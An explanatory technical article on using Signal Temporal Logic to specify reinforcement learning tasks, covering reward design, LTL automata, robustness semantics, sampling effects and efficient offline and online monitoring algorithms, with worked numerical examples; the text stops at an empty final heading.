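# Signal Temporal Logic as a Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning, and What It Costs

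## Telling a learning agent what to do over time

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position or a circuit's voltage. An STL formula can require, for example, that a temperature never exceed 80 degrees and that it fall below 40 within ten minutes of a shutdown. A program can then compute from a recording of the temperature whether the requirement was met, and by what margin. Engineers first used STL to check simulations of electronic circuits. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also used it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act.

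The usual way to tell such an agent what to do is a reward, a number that it receives after each action and tries to accumulate. Rewards work well for many tasks, but less well when the task has a deadline, an order of steps or a prohibition that holds throughout. Temporal logics express these requirements directly.

### A robot on a grid

As an example, a robot moves around a floor of 20 square cells. One cell holds its charger and another opens onto a stairwell. Once a minute the robot tries to move up, down, left or right. Its wheels slip, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and to each side of that direction with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is.

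The robot's cell is its state and the attempted move is its action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another and the rewards. It is named for the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, however the robot got there.

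If the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and R(s) is the reward in state s, its return is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three minutes from now adds 0.729 to the return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Usually the agent does not know the slip probabilities and has to learn from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action: an estimate of the return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Each time the agent moves from s to a new state s′ and receives a reward R, it updates the entry:

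Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate. Suppose the table starts at zero, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and arriving at the charger earns 1. The first time the robot steps right onto the charger, the entry for "move right" in the neighbouring cell becomes 0.5. The next time it moves right from one cell further away, that cell's entry becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. In this way, value spreads backwards from the charger to more distant cells. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) restates that in a finite MDP, the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable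 pace.

The guarantee applies only to goals expressed as a sum of rewards received at each step, and to policies that depend only on the current state.

### Where a sum of rewards goes wrong

The robot's task is to reach the charger every 15 minutes and never enter the stairwell. A natural first attempt at a reward function gives a reward of 1 for each arrival at the charger and a penalty of c for each entry into the stairwell.

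This sum leaves out the deadline. Suppose the robot can inspect rooms on either of two hour-long rounds. One passes the charger every 12 minutes, five times in all. The other passes it six times in the first 20 minutes and then spends 40 minutes in a far wing. The first round meets the deadline and earns 5. The second earns 6 despite missing it badly. Discounting does not help, because the second round's passes all come early. The designer could penalize the far wing, but that would fix the problem only in this building. A reward that depends only on the robot's cell cannot express the deadline, because the cell does not show how long ago the robot last charged.

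Choosing c is also difficult. If a shortcut through the stairwell gets the robot to the charger every 4 minutes instead of every 12, then with c = 0.5 an hour of shortcuts earns 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, compared with 5 for the safe route. In another building, the only route to the charger may run along the edge of the stairwell, with a one-in-ten chance of slipping in on each trip. A penalty of 20 then gives each trip a negative average reward, so the robot maximizes its reward by staying still until its battery dies.

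For some environments no penalty is right. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, construct a case in which the aim is to reach a goal without touching a bad state. The discount factor is 0.8 and the goal pays 1. Action a₁ leads through a bad state for one step and then on to the goal. Action a₂ leads cleanly to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with slip probability p the agent lands in a bad state and stays there forever. The right choice is always a₂, which succeeds with probability 1 − p where a₁ never succeeds. The expected returns are:

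- for a₁: 0.64 − 0.8c
- for a₂: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pc

The factor 4 is the discounted sum of one penalty per step forever. When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes a₂ the better choice. When p is 0.3, a₁ is better whatever the penalty, because a₂ has the larger expected penalty (1.2c, compared with 0.8c for a₁). The reversal begins at p = 0.2, where the two expected penalties are equal. It occurs because a discounted sum depends on the expected number of encounters with bad states, while the task depends only on whether any occur.

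Littman and colleagues concede that the example is a bit contrived, but they report seeing the same effect in large, natural state spaces. They still see a place for rewards, which they think work best when every outcome can be valued in a common unit such as time, money or energy. They doubt that anyone can assign a meaningful value to a scuffed wall.

Adding one bit of memory to the agent's state fixes the example. The bit records whether the agent has touched a bad state yet, and reaching the goal gives a reward only if it has not. Then a₁ earns nothing and a₂ earns 0.64(1 − p), which is more for every p below 1. The designer no longer needs to know the slip probability. The reward still depends only on the state, but the state now includes the relevant part of the past.

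### Linear Temporal Logic

What an agent must remember is not always obvious. With temporal logic, the designer writes the task as a formula, and an algorithm works out what the agent must remember. The best-known temporal logic is Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs.

LTL starts from propositions, statements that are true or false at each step. For the robot, "charger" is true when it stands on the charging cell and "stairwell" when it is in the stairwell. The connectives "not", "and" and "or" combine propositions, and temporal operators relate different steps. "Next p" means that p holds at the following step. "p until q" means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. The two most used operators are derived from "until". "Eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step, and "always p" means that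 p holds now and at every later step. They are written as ◇ and □, or as F and G.

Littman and colleagues show that many textbook tasks of reinforcement learning have short LTL formulas:

| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Drive a car to the top of a hill | eventually top |
| Balance a pole on a cart | always not dropped |
| Fetch a passenger, then deliver them | eventually (fetched and eventually delivered) |
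| Swing a pendulum up and hold it there | eventually always upright |
| Reach a goal while avoiding a bad cell | (not bad) until goal |

The closest short LTL formula to the robot's task is "(always eventually charger) and (always not stairwell)". The first half means that however long the robot has been running, it will visit the charger again, but this leaves out the 15 minutes.

### From formula to automaton

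An LTL formula can be translated mechanically into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads which propositions are true at each step and changes state accordingly. For the robot's formula, three states are enough: "waiting", "just charged" and "failed". From either of the first two, reading "charger" moves the automaton to "just charged", reading "stairwell" moves it to "failed", and reading neither moves it to "waiting". It never leaves "failed". The automaton accepts a run if the run passes through "just charged" infinitely often, and an automaton with this type of acceptance condition is called a Büchi automaton.

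The automaton then runs alongside the robot, and the pair (cell, automaton state) becomes the agent's state. This is the product of the MDP and the automaton. When the robot moves, the cell changes with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton state changes by its own fixed rule. Twenty cells and three automaton states give 60 product states. The automaton state holds everything about the past that matters to the formula, so a policy needs only the current pair, and ordinary Q-learning applies again.

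A reward defined on the product can then represent the task itself. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the agent a reward of 1 − β in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor is β after an accepting state and γ, which is much closer to 1, after any other state. A run that keeps returning to accepting states has a total discounted reward, or return, close to 1. A run that visits them n times and then fails has a return of at most 1 − βⁿ, so with β = 0.99 a robot that charges five times and then falls into the stairwell gets at most about 0.049. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that as γ tends to 1, and β tends to 1 more slowly, a policy's expected return tends to the probability that it satisfies the formula. For γ close enough to 1, the policy with the highest expected return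 is also the one most likely to do the task.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme on a grid of 20 cells with the slip probabilities described above, using 100,000 training episodes. In one task, the robot had to reach either of two safe regions and stay there while avoiding unsafe cells. The automaton had 4 states, so its product with the grid had 80. The shortest route carried a 0.2 chance of entering an unsafe cell, and the learned policy took another route that reached a safe region with probability 1. At some point, the automaton has to fix which region the robot will stay in. Bozkurt and colleagues made this choice an extra action, which the agent learns to take at the right time.

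The second task was to check on a baby repeatedly, return to the charger between checks, notify an adult if the baby had woken, and avoid a danger zone. A translation program turned the six-clause formula into an automaton with 47 states, and the product had 940 states. Nobody had to design the 47 automaton states by hand, and a lot of later work on STL tries to regain this convenience.

### What LTL leaves out, and where STL came from

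LTL can specify the order of events but not the time between them. "Always eventually charger" allows a month between charges. A designer can add a deadline by chaining "next" operators, so that the formula requires the charger now, or at the next step, or at the one after, up to 15 steps ahead. The automaton then has to count the steps since the last charge. At one step per minute, it needs 16 states for the count and one for failure, so the product grows from 60 states to 340. At one step per second, the formula has to be rewritten for the same 15-minute deadline, and the automaton needs 902 states, which increases the product to 18,040.

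The unbounded "always" makes learning difficult in a different way. Littman and colleagues consider two actions that each keep the agent in a good state with some unknown probability per step. If that probability is exactly 1, the agent is certain to satisfy "always good", but if it is 0.999, the agent will eventually leave the good state, so the probability of satisfying the formula is 0. No fixed number of trials is enough to reliably distinguish the two cases. Their remedy, geometric LTL, gives every operator a random expiry time. If that time averages ten steps, a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving at each step lowers the probability of success by only about one percentage point.

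Physical systems also have real-valued states, which LTL can describe only through true-or-false propositions. If "near the stairwell" means closer than half a metre, a robot 49 centimetres away and a robot one centimetre away get the same label. A whole run is also judged only as a success or a failure, so a robot that reaches its charger ten seconds late gets the same result as one that never set out. Early in training almost every run fails, and if all failures get the same reward, the agent has no indication of which one came closer to succeeding.

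STL has numerical predicates, time bounds on its operators and a measure of how well a signal satisfies a formula. It originated in the design of chips with analog parts, not in robotics or machine learning. VERIMAG, a research laboratory in Grenoble, lists a 2004 paper by Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković, *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, as its first to define the language. Engineers tested these chip designs by simulation, where a few nanoseconds of circuit behaviour could take hours or days to compute, and they checked the waveforms largely with hand-written scripts. Maler and Ničković started from real-time logics that had already put time intervals on the operators of LTL, and they added inequalities on real-valued signals. Their method turns a formula into a monitor, a program that reads a simulated waveform and reports whether it satisfies the formula.

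*Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a later overview by Maler and Ničković, gives a typical requirement: a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. They applied monitors for such requirements to a flash memory design and a memory interface. Monitoring catches faults in the runs the engineer simulates, but it doesn't prove that other runs meet the requirements.

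A reinforcement learning agent has to find behaviour that satisfies a formula, whereas a monitor only has to check it. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt with STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, training simulated robots with Q-learning. They noted that an automaton can track the history for LTL, but that STL's time bounds make such an automaton difficult to construct. They instead included a stretch of the robot's recent past in the state.

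## How an STL formula judges a signal

STL has two sets of rules for evaluating a formula on a recorded signal. The first gives a verdict of true or false, and the second, which has the same structure, gives a number called the robustness. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) developed robustness for Metric Temporal Logic, a closely related language, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Donzé and Maler (2010) restated it for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*.

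### The grammar

The smallest formula is a predicate, an inequality f(s) ≥ 0, where f is a real-valued function of the signal's value at one moment. For example, "s is at least 5" becomes s − 5 ≥ 0. A predicate can combine several components of a signal, as in x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0. A predicate cannot compare values at different moments, so "the temperature has dropped ten degrees in the last minute" needs an extra signal that records the drop.

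Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the full grammar, in which φ stands for any formula and the vertical bars separate the ways to build one:

φ ::= true | f(s) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ₁ and φ₂ | φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂

The remaining operators are abbreviations:

- "φ₁ or φ₂" is short for "not (not φ₁ and not φ₂)"
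- "eventually[a,b] φ" is short for "true until[a,b] φ"
- "always[a,b] φ" is short for "not eventually[a,b] not φ"

The interval [a,b] counts from the moment at which the operator applies. When one operator sits inside another, each moment in the outer interval starts its own inner interval. Suppose c is the robot's distance to its charger and d its distance to the stairwell, both in metres. Its task for one hour, with time in minutes, is then

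always[0,45] eventually[0,15] (0.5 − c ≥ 0) and always[0,60] (d − 0.5 ≥ 0)

Starting from each minute up to the 45th, the robot must come within half a metre of the charger at some point in the next 15 minutes. It must also stay at least half a metre from the stairwell for the whole hour.

### The rules

In this table, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at time t.

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness at time t |
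|---|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ 0 | f(s(t)) ≥ 0 | f(s(t)) |
| not φ | φ does not hold at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | both hold at t | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one holds at t | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every t′ from t + a to t + b | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over those t′ |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some t′ from t + a to t + b | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over those t′ |
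| φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ holds at some t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ₁ holds from t to t′ | the maximum over those t′ of: the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t to t′ |

The robustness of a whole signal is its robustness at time 0. Donzé and Maler show why the two columns match. If true is +1 and false is −1, then "and" is a minimum, "or" is a maximum and "not" is a change of sign. Robustness uses the same arithmetic, but its first row gives the value of f instead of its sign. "Always" is a chain of "and", so it takes the value at the worst moment, and "eventually" is a chain of "or", so it takes the value at the best moment.

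### An example by hand

Take a signal with the samples 4, 6, 3, 2, 5.5 and 4 at times 0 to 5, and the formula

always[0,3] eventually[0,2] (s ≥ 5)

The computation works outwards from the predicate:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Margin, s − 5 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Largest margin within the next 2 steps | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |

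At time 2, for instance, "eventually" takes the largest of −2, −3 and 0.5. "Always" takes the smallest of the four values in the bottom row, so the robustness is 0.5 and the signal satisfies the formula. If the fifth sample were 4.5 instead of 5.5, its margin would be −0.5, and so would the last two entries of the bottom row and the robustness.

The formula "(s ≥ 2.5) until[0,4] (s ≥ 5)" means that s reaches 5 within four steps and does not drop below 2.5 before then. On the original signal, s exceeds 5 by 1 at time 1, and its smallest margin over 2.5 up to that point is 1.5, at time 0. The smaller of these two margins is 1. No other time gives a larger value, so the robustness is 1.

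Papers differ on when the first condition must start to hold. Donzé and Maler start it at the present moment, while Jagabathula and colleagues start it at t + a, when the interval opens. If the interval is [4,5] instead of [0,4], Donzé and Maler's rule gives −0.5 because s was only 2 at time 3, while starting the check at time 4 gives +0.5. Jagabathula and colleagues' printed robustness rule also swaps the two subformulas, which contradicts their own true-or-false rule. Taken literally, it would score the [0,4] formula −1, as if s had to be at least 5 from the start. The slip does not affect their learning agent, which never computes robustness.

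### The horizon

The example needed samples up to time 5, because the last window opens at time 3 and lasts 2 steps. This length, 5, is the formula's horizon. Aksaray and colleagues compute it recursively, and Fainekos and Pappas supply the rule for "until":

- a predicate has horizon 0
- "not φ" has the horizon of φ
- "φ₁ and φ₂" and "φ₁ or φ₂" have the larger of the two horizons
- "always[a,b] φ" and "eventually[a,b] φ" have horizon b plus the horizon of φ
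- "φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂" has horizon b plus the larger of the two horizons

*Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) defines the horizon of a formula as the largest sum of upper time limits along any chain of nested operators. In the robot example, the charging half of the formula gives 45 + 15 = 60 and the stairwell half gives 60, so the horizon is 60 minutes. An "always" without an upper limit has an infinite horizon, so no finite recording can show that it holds.

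The horizon determines when a learning agent can receive its score. In *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Curry and Speranzon (2026) trained an agent on a grid game, using robustness scaled between −1 and 1 as the reward. They could compute robustness only for a complete run, so the agent received no reward until each episode ended at step 195.

Monitoring programs still need a convention for recordings that stop early. *ScanSTL* (2026), which computes robustness at every start time, cuts each window off at the last sample and treats the maximum over an empty window as −∞ and the minimum as +∞. Donzé and Maler instead extend the last value indefinitely. If the example signal stopped after its fourth sample, either convention would give a robustness of −3, although the complete signal scores 0.5. An "always" formula can instead score too high on a recording that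 stops early, because its score can stay good until the moment of failure.

### One moment decides the score

Suppose the third sample in the example rises from 3 to 4.9, just below 5. The robustness remains 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the fourth and last samples were also 4.9. This effect is called masking, and it occurs because each minimum or maximum returns one value and discards the rest.

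In the example, that value comes from time 4. Raising the sample there from 5.5 to 6 raises the robustness from 0.5 to 1. Raising it further has no effect, because the sample at time 1 then determines the robustness. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls the time that determines the robustness the critical time point and warns that it is easy to misidentify when operators are nested. The outer minimum in the example falls at start times 2 and 3, but changing the signal slightly at those times does not affect the robustness. The sample to change is the one at time 4, which the inner operator selects.

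Masking also affects "until". *LogSTOP* (2025), a paper on scoring sequences of predictions, compares two sequences that differ only in a detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present at one step, 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other. Both get the same robustness because another value sets the minimum inside "until".

Relying on a single moment to set the robustness score is often acceptable for monitoring, since an engineer usually wants to know the worst case. It is a bigger problem for a learning agent, which gets no credit for improving any other part of its run. Smoothed versions of robustness let more moments contribute but are less exact.

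Aksaray and colleagues give an example with two places to visit. Region A is the stretch of a line where s lies between 5 and 6, and region B is where s lies between 1 and 2. The requirement is to visit both every 3 minutes for 10 minutes:

always[0,7] (eventually[0,3] A and eventually[0,3] B)

The margin inside A is the smaller of s − 5 and 6 − s, which peaks at 0.5 in the centre. The margin inside B also peaks at 0.5, so no signal can score more than that. The first of Aksaray and colleagues' two signals scores 0.35 because, in its worst 3-minute window, it got no further than 0.35 inside one of the regions. Going deeper into the other region would not have raised the score. The second signal scores −1 because, in its worst window, it came no closer than 1 unit to a region it had to visit. Aksaray and colleagues trace its failure to the first three minutes, in which it never reaches B,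 so nothing it does afterwards can make the score positive.

### What a positive score guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas define the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment. A formula divides all possible signals into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. A satisfying signal's margin is its distance to the nearest violating one, which they call the robustness degree. Computing it directly requires a description of the whole set of satisfying signals, which is rarely available.

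The recursive rules need only the one signal, and Fainekos and Pappas prove that the absolute value of the result never exceeds the true distance. If a signal has nonzero robustness r, every signal that stays less than |r| away from it at every moment gets the same verdict. The example signal scored 0.5, so all six samples could be off by 0.4 at once and the signal would still satisfy the formula. Likewise, if a robot's planned path scores 0.5 and its controller always keeps it within 0.3 of that path, every actual run completes the task. The guarantee requires a separately established bound on the disturbance.

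The robustness score can be much smaller than the true distance. Fainekos and Pappas take a signal s that is constantly 0 and the formula "always (s is between −1 and 2, or s is between −2 and 1)". Each alternative has a margin of 1, so the score is 1. But s can move anywhere between −2 and 2 without violating the formula, so the true distance is 2. The formula "always (s ≥ 0 or s ≤ 0)" holds for every signal, but the constant signal still scores 0. The gap comes from "or", "eventually" and "until". If a satisfied formula combines predicates using only "and" and "always", the score equals the true distance.

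A score of exactly zero does not determine whether the signal satisfies the formula. At s = 5, the predicates "s ≥ 5" and "s > 5" both have a score of 0, but only the first is true.

Donzé and Maler measure a predicate's margin by the value of f, so their version of the guarantee applies to changes in f, which can be larger than the changes in the signal itself. Suppose x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 has the value 1. If x₁ and x₂ each fall by 0.4, the expression falls by 1.2 and the predicate becomes false, although neither component moved by as much as 1. Fainekos and Pappas instead use the distance from the point (x₁, x₂) to the boundary where the predicate becomes false. In this example that distance is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the predicate stays true if the point moves less than that in any direction.

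### Probability and units

Robustness describes one recorded signal, not the probability that an agent will succeed. Suppose one policy scores 0.2 on every run, while another scores 2 on 70 per cent of runs and fails the other 30 per cent with a score of −1. The second has the higher expected robustness, 1.1, although the first never fails. Aksaray and colleagues therefore treat maximizing the probability of satisfaction and maximizing expected robustness as two separate problems. The choice depends on whether the designer cares more about failures or about margins.

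The robustness score also depends on units. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the stairwell and has come as close as 0.8 metres, its robustness is 0.3 in metres and 30 in centimetres. The requirement is met either way. When two requirements must both hold, the score is the smaller of their margins, so the choice of unit can change which requirement sets it. Suppose the battery must also stay above 20 per cent and falls to 22. With distance in metres, the margins are 0.3 and 2, and the stairwell sets the score. With distance in centimetres, they are 30 and 2, and the battery sets it. An agent trained on this score would have a reason to keep further from the stairs in the first case and to charge more in the second. Designers can rescale the predicates to make them comparable, but they then have to decide how many centimetres are worth one per cent of charge.

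### Margin in time

Robustness measures how far a signal's values can shift without changing whether it satisfies the formula, so it can be high even when the signal barely meets a deadline. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must become positive at some point within an interval. One is positive for most of the interval, another has only a brief spike, and the third turns positive just before the interval ends. All three have the same robustness because they reach the same maximum, even though a slight delay would make the third violate the formula.

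Donzé and Maler also define a margin in time, called time robustness. At time t, they measure how long a predicate has already had its current truth value (the left time robustness) and how long it will keep that value (the right time robustness). Both are positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. Minima, maxima and sign changes then combine these values as before. If the left time robustness is 2 minutes, the verdict stays the same under any delay of less than 2 minutes. The right time robustness gives the corresponding margin for events that come early.

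For example, a formula might require a signal to reach a threshold within 12 minutes. The signal reaches the threshold at minute 10, rises steadily to 2 units above it at minute 12, and falls back to the threshold at minute 14. The robustness is 2 units. The left time robustness is 2 minutes, because at minute 12 the predicate has been true for that long. If the signal were delayed by 1.9 minutes, it would still satisfy the formula, but its robustness would fall to 0.1 units.

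The margins in value and time trade off. If the designer requires the signal to be at least 1 unit above the threshold, only minutes 11 to 13 count, and the tolerance for delay drops from 2 minutes to 1. Donzé and Maler combine the two by computing the time margin for each required margin in value. The 2021 paper *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* defines left and right time robustness for sampled signals. In papers, "robustness" without qualification usually refers to the margin in value.

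### What happens between samples

Donzé and Maler define STL over continuous time, but a learning agent samples its environment at discrete steps. The simplest approach applies the rules to the samples alone. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017), for example, computes "always[0,2.1]" as a minimum over the samples taken in that interval. Donzé and Maler instead connect the samples with straight lines and take minima and maxima over the resulting curve.

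The two approaches can disagree about whether a signal satisfies the formula. With straight lines between its samples, the example signal 4, 6, 3, 2, 5.5, 4 drops below 5 at about time 1.33 and returns at about 3.86. It stays below 5 for about 2.5 time units, longer than the 2 that the formula allows. The worst window opens at about time 1.62, and the highest value in it is 4.15, so the robustness is about −0.85. The sampled version gives 0.5 because it checks only the windows that open at times 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both results are correct, because the two versions state different requirements.

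Sampling can also leave a requirement untested. If no sample falls between times 1 and 2, "always[1,2] φ" is true for every φ, because there is nothing to check. Fainekos and Pappas describe a recording that lasts until time 2.4, with a sample every 0.5. The last sample is at time 2, so "always[2.2,4.2] φ" is true even if the signal violates φ from 2.2 onwards.

Samples can be enough to show that a continuous signal satisfies a formula. The designer needs a limit on how much the signal can change from one sample to the next, and the samples must be close enough together that every time window contains some. The designer then makes the formula slightly stricter by widening the time windows of "always" and shortening those of "eventually". If the sampled robustness of this stricter formula exceeds the limit on change between samples, the continuous signal satisfies the original formula.

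One of their examples is the signal sin t + sin 2t, sampled every 0.2 time units. Its slope never exceeds 3, so it can change by at most 0.6 between samples. Whenever the signal reaches 1.5, it must drop to −1 or lower between π and 2π time units later. The sampled robustness of the tightened formula is about 0.743, which is more than 0.6, so the continuous signal meets the requirement. The example with six samples fails this test because its values change by up to 3.5 per step and its score is 0.5.

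If sampling is regular and the formula's time limits fall on sampling instants, Fainekos and Pappas can also put upper and lower bounds on the continuous robustness. In a simulated feedback system sampled every 0.01 seconds, the sampled robustness was about 0.238 and the largest change between samples was about 0.049, so the continuous robustness lay between 0.189 and 0.286. The method needs a reliable limit on how fast the signal changes, which is hard to obtain in reinforcement learning because the dynamics are usually unknown. Aksaray and colleagues judge the sampled trajectory and note that conclusions about the continuous one hold only if the system meets similar conditions.

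## Checking a signal is cheap, finding one is not

A program can usually compute the robustness of a recorded signal in a fraction of a second, but finding a signal that satisfies the formula can take hours, even for a simple robot whose dynamics are completely known.

### Working up the formula

An STL formula has a tree structure. In "always[0,3] eventually[0,2] (s ≥ 5)", "always" is at the top, "eventually" is below it and the predicate is at the bottom. A monitor works from the bottom up, computing the robustness of each subformula at every time, because the result of the operator above may depend on all of these values. The rows of the earlier worked example followed this order.

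Most of the computation goes into evaluating the time windows. The simplest program scans each window from scratch. An hour-long recording at 100 samples per second has 360,000 samples, and a 15-minute window covers about 90,000 of them, so scanning every window that fits in the recording takes about 24 billion comparisons.

Neighbouring windows share almost all their samples, so most of these comparisons are repeats. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) avoids them with an algorithm by Daniel Lemire, which keeps a list of samples that could still become the maximum of some window. When a new sample arrives, the algorithm deletes values from the end of the list until it reaches a larger one or the list is empty. The deleted values are no longer needed, because the new sample is at least as large and stays in the window longer. The algorithm then adds the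 new sample at the end and removes the first sample once it has left the window, so the first value in the list is always the current window's maximum.

For the margins of the example signal and a window of three samples, the list develops as follows:

| Time | New margin | List afterwards | Maximum of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | −2 | 1, −2 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1, −2, −3 | 1 |
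| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.5, −1 | 0.5 |

Each comparison either deletes a value from the list or ends the work on the new sample. Every sample enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so n samples need at most 2n comparisons, however long the window is. For the hour-long recording, that limit is 720,000 comparisons instead of 24 billion. The same algorithm computes a sliding minimum if we reverse the signs.

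"Until" needs one more step. Donzé and colleagues prove that "φ until[a,b] ψ" has the same robustness as

eventually[a,b] ψ and always[0,a] (φ until ψ)

The "until" on the right has no time limits, and a single backward pass through the signal computes it. The sliding window computes the rest of the expression.

### The price of nesting

The full algorithm of Donzé and colleagues has a running time of

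O(|φ| · d^h(φ) · |w|)

Here |φ| is the number of nodes in the formula's tree, |w| is the number of samples in the longest input signal and d is a constant. The height h(φ) is the largest number of "and" and "until" operators on any path from the top of the tree to the bottom. "Always" and "eventually" also count because they abbreviate formulas with "until", but "not" does not. The robot's charging task has height 3, counting the "and" at the top and the "always" and "eventually" below it.

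The running time is therefore proportional to the length of the signal, but the bound grows exponentially with the formula's height. This happens because the algorithm draws straight lines between samples. When two such signals cross, their minimum has a corner at the crossing, which the algorithm has to store as a new sample. The minimum can have up to four times as many samples as the longer of the two signals, and the next operator up has to process all of them.

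Donzé and colleagues construct a family of formulas in which each additional level adds 3 units of height and doubles the number of samples. They also tested random formulas on random signals of 1,000 samples. At height 20, the result had anywhere from about a hundredth to more than 10,000 times as many samples as the input. On average, the number of samples grew by a factor of about 1.12 per unit of height, or roughly tenfold at height 20. They doubt that people write such deeply nested formulas, because the formulas are hard to understand.

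If a monitor works only with samples at fixed time steps, as most reinforcement learning code does, no subformula has more values than the signal has samples. The exponential factor then disappears, and the computation time is proportional to the size of the formula times the length of the signal.

In experiments by Donzé and colleagues, evaluating a formula with 50 nodes took about 25 microseconds per sample, or 2.5 seconds for 100,000 samples. Evaluating a single "until[1,31]" on a 100,000-sample signal took 0.22 seconds, compared with 505 seconds for an earlier tool, DP-TaLiRo. On signals of 100 samples, DP-TaLiRo was faster at "eventually", taking 0.7 milliseconds compared with about 3 milliseconds.

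### Judging a signal before it ends

These algorithms require a complete recording. An online monitor evaluates the signal as it arrives, so an engineer can stop a long simulation as soon as the outcome is certain. In *Robust online monitoring of signal temporal logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2017) compute an interval that contains every robustness value the finished signal could still have.

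At a time already observed, a predicate's interval is a single number, its margin. At a future time, it runs from the smallest to the largest margin that the signal's physical range allows. The usual rules then apply separately to the lower and upper ends, except that "not" also swaps them.

Suppose s always lies between 0 and 10, so that the margin s − 5 lies between −5 and 5. For the example signal and the formula "always[0,3] eventually[0,2] (s ≥ 5)", the interval develops like this:

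| Last sample seen | Value of s | Interval for the final robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 4 | −5 to 5 |
| Time 1 | 6 | −5 to 5 |
| Time 2 | 3 | −5 to 1 |
| Time 3 | 2 | −3 to 1 |
| Time 4 | 5.5 | exactly 0.5 |

The first window ends at time 2, and its maximum of 1 caps the final robustness at 1. The monitor can compute the final robustness at time 4, before the horizon of 5. If the signal were 4.5 at time 4, as in the earlier variant, no later sample could make the run satisfy the specification.

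The interval never grows as samples arrive. If its lower end is positive, the signal will satisfy the formula whatever happens next, and if its upper end is negative, the signal will violate the formula. The interval can be wider than necessary, though. For "s ≥ 5 or s ≤ 5" at a future time, both halves have the interval from −5 to 5, and so does the whole formula, even though it is always true and its robustness can never be negative. Deshmukh and colleagues state that their rules give the exact range of possible values, but their proof for the operators shows only that the interval contains every possible value, which is enough for stopping early.

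They tested the method on an industrial diesel engine model that runs five times slower than real time. For one limit on overshoot, the monitor stopped 801 of 1,000 simulations early and cut the total simulation time from 33.4 hours to 26.2. For a limit whose time window extended to the end of every run, it could not stop any simulations early, and the extra bookkeeping added about three minutes.

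A second test used simulated robots controlled by students' programs, with nine formulas that detect typical mistakes. Stopping early saved up to 24 per cent of the simulation time. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the monitoring overhead as below 1 per cent, but for a formula about hill climbing they measured about 25 minutes of monitoring, while stopping early saved only 6 minutes. Recomputing everything at each new sample would have taken more than 5 hours.

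Formulas without a time limit need a different approach. For "always eventually (s ≥ 5)", the interval stays at −5 to 5 forever, because later samples can always change the result. Deshmukh and colleagues instead score such formulas on the samples seen so far. They prove that a monitor can do this with memory that doesn't grow with the length of the signal, though it can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

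Online monitors also work in reinforcement learning. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) update the interval after each of the agent's actions and trigger an event when one of the interval's bounds passes a threshold. An event can end an episode in which the agent is stuck. They recommend formulas with short horizons for this purpose, because the interval for a formula with a long horizon often gives little information until the episode is nearly over.

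### Scoring many signals at once

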